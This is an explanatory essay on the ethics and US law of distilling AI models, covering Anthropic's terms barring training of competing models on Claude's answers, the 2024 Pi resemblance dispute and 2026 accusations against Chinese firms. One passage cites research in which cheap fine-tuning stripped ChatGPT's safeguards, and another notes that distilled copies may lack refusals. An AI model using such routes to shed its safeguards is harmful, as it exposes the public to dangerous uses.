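In March 2024, Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2024) barred people with personal accounts from using Claude to build competing products, and in particular "to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which took effect in October 2025 and was still online in July 2026, kept this clause and added a ban on reselling the company's services.

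Anthropic's separate terms for businesses, the *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024), in force from 1 May 2024, barred them from using Claude to train competing models "except as expressly approved by Anthropic". A copy of the terms archived that April has the same wording, so the ban probably also applied during the dispute over Pi.

A company that accepts Anthropic's terms and then trains a rival chatbot on Claude's answers has broken its word. One objection is that nobody negotiates such terms and that they deprive customers of part of what they have bought. According to Anthropic's undated help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, customers own Claude's answers and may use them to train tools for tasks such as summarising or searching text, but not general-purpose chatbots. The owner of a text can ordinarily learn from it for any purpose, including competing with the seller.

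That objection is better suited to a consumer who clicked "agree" without reading than to an AI company with lawyers. Inflection's own terms for developers, which carry a 2025 copyright date, forbid customers to use its model's output to develop competing AI models, even though they assign customers any rights in that output. These terms are too late to show the company's policy in March 2024, but a business that imposes a rule on its customers can't easily argue that the same rule is unreasonable when a supplier imposes it.

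The contract argument applies only to people who use Anthropic's service, because only they accept its terms. If Claude's style had reached Inflection-2.5 through contaminated training data, that would not have broken the terms, however strong the resemblance.

### Using another company's investment

Anthropic's help page also gives a commercial reason for the ban, which is that customers who train rival models on Claude's answers use the company's "infrastructure and investment" to compete with it. A competitor that skips much of the expensive research can charge less, and if everyone could do this freely, companies would have less reason to pay for the research.

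The usual objection is that AI companies built their own models from other people's work, mostly without asking. Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, examine this conflict in a law review article, *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025). They point out that many developers defend their training on scraped web pages as fair use, the part of US copyright law that permits some copying without permission. The same developers then use contracts to stop competitors from making a similar argument about their models' answers. Henderson and Lemley call this an "uncomfortable asymmetry".

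Even if an AI company is hypocritical to object to distillation, that doesn't make distillation acceptable. If it is wrong to train on other people's work without permission, it is wrong whether that work is human writing or a model's output. But a company that condemns distillation and defends training on human writing without permission needs to name a relevant difference between them.

One possible difference between distilling a model and training on people's work is competition. A chatbot distilled from Claude is a direct substitute for Claude, while one trained on novels is a poor substitute for a novel. This difference is smaller for journalists and programmers, whose customers may well use a chatbot instead. Another possible difference is consent, because the distiller accepted terms that forbade the training. But many websites have terms too, and Henderson and Lemley note that some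 model developers may not have followed them. The distiller has a stronger case on payment, because it generally buys the answers, while most of the people who wrote the web pages received nothing.

The argument from investment is therefore awkward for a company that defends its own unlicensed training. Someone who objects both to that and to training on other companies' models, such as an author whose books were included in a training set, can make the argument more easily.

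Defenders of distillation also call it a standard technique. Anthropic agrees that it is "widely used and legitimate" and says leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. That shows that the method is acceptable, but not that a developer may use it on a competitor's model. There is better evidence that people commonly used it that way. Henderson and Lemley describe Alpaca, a model that Stanford researchers trained in 2023 on answers from OpenAI, and a "flood" of similar models and datasets. They also cite a news report that a prominent researcher left Google because the company had trained on OpenAI's output, which Google denied.

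The practice was common, which shows that developers disagreed about the norm. But common practice is weak evidence that something is right, particularly when the people doing it have agreed not to. The rules also changed. Meta's licence for Llama 2 forbade using the model's output to improve other language models. A year later, for Llama 3.1, Meta dropped that ban and required developers who built on the model to put "Llama" at the start of their model's name.

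### Copying abilities without safeguards

Anthropic's other reason is safety. The company trains Claude to refuse certain requests, such as help with biological weapons, and monitors how people use it. In its 2026 announcement, it argued that models built through illicit distillation were unlikely to keep those protections, and that if their developers released them openly, nobody could control who used the copied abilities.

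The mechanism is plausible, because a developer that asks only programming questions will collect Claude's programming habits and very few of its refusals. But that developer can add its own safeguards, and a model built without distillation can also lack them. The danger comes from releasing a capable model without safeguards, and distillation adds to it by making capable models cheaper to build. Anthropic's announcement includes no test of whether the accused companies' models were less safe than Claude.

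The protections on the original models were also fairly weak. Henderson and Lemley cite research in which researchers spent less than a dollar on further training through OpenAI's own customisation service and produced a version of ChatGPT with no safeguards.

The ban's wording also fits the commercial reason better than the safety one. It covers any competing chatbot, however careful the developer is, and Anthropic permits training on Claude's answers when the resulting tool doesn't compete. The two reasons overlap, since general-purpose chatbots are both the main competitors and the models with the widest range of dangerous uses. But the safety argument would have been weak in Pi's case, because Pi's makers had deliberately constrained the chatbot.

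### What US law can reach

Copyright law offers Anthropic little help because it protects the work of human authors. Henderson and Lemley describe 2023 guidance from the US Copyright Office that compares a prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist. When a person asks for a poem, the machine determines the rhymes and the words. In March 2025 a federal appeals court agreed, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, that a copyrighted work needs a human author. A user who heavily edits Claude's answer may hold copyright in the result, but Anthropic would not. Anthropic's terms also assign users its rights, "if any", in the answers.

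A contract claim is more promising, and it has to pass three tests.

The first question is whether the parties made a contract at all. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), the federal appeals court for California and other western states distinguished terms posted somewhere on a website, which don't bind visitors, from terms that users must click to accept, which do. Terms mentioned beside a sign-in button fall in between. Henderson and Lemley found that people had to accept Anthropic's terms to open a Claude account. If Inflection's staff had opened accounts to collect answers, they would probably have entered into a contract.

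Next, a court would have to decide whether federal copyright law overrides the contract, a doctrine called preemption. Contracts fall under state law, and a state can't create its own version of copyright. American courts disagree about when a contract does this:

- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court in Chicago enforced a licence that restricted the use of a database. It reasoned that a contract binds only those who agree to it, whereas copyright binds everyone. Many courts have followed it.
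- In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), an appeals court in New York rejected a claim by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. Genius didn't own the lyrics, so it sued Google for copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. The court held that Genius was trying to control copying, which is the business of copyright law.
- In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California, William Alsup, rejected X's attempt to stop a company from collecting and selling public posts. He wrote that X was trying to set up "its own private copyright system" over material it didn't own.

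Henderson and Lemley consider the Genius case almost identical to a dispute over distillation, since an AI company likewise has no copyright in the text it wants to control. They expect bans on training competing models to be harder to enforce than bans on harmful uses such as impersonation, which protect interests outside copyright. Their forecast is reasonable but far from certain, because a court that follows *ProCD* could enforce the ban. Anthropic's consumer terms send disputes to courts in San Francisco, and Henderson and Lemley say only that courts in that region will "perhaps" take the stricter view. Its commercial terms of May 2024 send most disputes to private arbitration, so a dispute between two AI companies might never produce a public ruling.

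Finally, the ban must comply with competition law. A company may usually refuse to deal with a rival, but courts are more suspicious when it serves customers only on the condition that they don't compete with it.

Even a valid contract would bind only the customer. If a customer published a large collection of Claude's answers and Inflection trained on it, Anthropic might have a claim against the customer, but probably none against Inflection. Henderson and Lemley also conclude that the federal laws against computer misuse and breaking digital locks would add little protection.

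When they wrote, no developer had sought damages or a court order against someone who broke such terms, although some had suspended accounts. One reason may be that an AI company that persuaded a court to enforce its terms against copying would also strengthen the terms of every website it had scraped, while losing would establish that competitors could ignore the ban.

### Inflection's disclosure of December 2025

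Inflection came closest to making a statement about distillation 21 months after the dispute, in its *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025), dated 22 December. A California law requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. The company wrote that some of its own datasets were "generated using synthetic distilled data". Synthetic data is text that a model has written. Inflection said it used such data to fill gaps in its training text, improve safety and teach skills such as reasoning.

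This doesn't name the teacher model, though someone who already suspected Inflection might read it as a confession. The teacher could have been a competitor's model, an open model whose licence allows distillation, or one of Inflection's own larger models. Anthropic says leading laboratories routinely distil their own models. In a notice published the same day, Inflection AI (2025) described the material as data "which we generate or create", and a company could write that in any of these cases.

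The statement doesn't connect the data to a particular model either. It covers the whole period since the company's founding in 2022, including the time after most of the staff had left for Microsoft. So it shows that Inflection has distilled some model at some time, as many AI companies have, but not whether Inflection-2.5 learned from Claude.

According to the same notice, Inflection also trains on information from people who use its products. If it did so in 2024, an answer from Claude that a user pasted into Pi could later have become training text, even if nobody at Inflection had used Claude.

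### The accusations of 2026

By 2026 the argument had moved from single answers on social media to relations between governments. On 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000, or about 1%, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

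OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives, according to Just Security, a law and national security website. TechInformed, a technology news site, reported that none of the three companies had yet publicly answered Anthropic's accusation.

Others accused Anthropic of hypocrisy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, described a sceptical reaction online. He noted that five months earlier Anthropic had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle a lawsuit over books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries.

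The comparison is fair, but the settlement was over how Anthropic had obtained the books, not over training on them. In June 2025 Judge Alsup, who had also decided the case between X and Bright Data, ruled that training Claude on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic's complaint against the Chinese companies is likewise partly about how they obtained Claude's answers. Using fraudulent accounts is wrong for reasons unrelated to distillation, so someone could think that anyone may train on Claude's answers and still object to lying to get them.

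In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

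Reuters' sources disagreed about how much distillation had helped Chinese companies. An unnamed US official said Washington regarded it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. This matters to the argument from investment, because a company that owes most of its progress to a rival's model has taken much more than one that used it to improve a few skills. Anthropic's figures can't settle the question because they count exchanges, and nobody outside the accused companies knows how much those exchanges improved their models.

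Anthropic relied on a different kind of evidence from that used against Pi, citing IP addresses and request metadata. It said the metadata led to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. It also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

| | Pi, March 2024 | Anthropic's accusation, February 2026 |
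|---|---|---|
| Evidence | One answer that closely matched Claude's | Account records covering over 16 million exchanges |
| Who could examine it | Anyone who saw the post | Anthropic and, in part, other companies that had seen the same activity |
| What it supports | Claude's words had reached Pi | The accused companies used Claude heavily |
| What it leaves open | How the words got there | How the companies used the answers, and how much they gained |

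Account records are much better evidence of deliberate collection than matching answers are, because a pasted answer or a contaminated web page doesn't produce thousands of accounts asking Claude similar questions. But the accuser holds those records, and Anthropic published its conclusions and a sample prompt without them. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, and a political one because it was campaigning for tighter controls on AI chip exports to China.

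Anthropic's server records could have helped explain the matching answers in March 2024. If Inflection had been forwarding its users' questions to Claude, or collecting answers in bulk, Anthropic's servers would have received the requests. Anthropic could have looked for them without knowing what the user had asked Pi. If it looked, it does not appear to have published the results.
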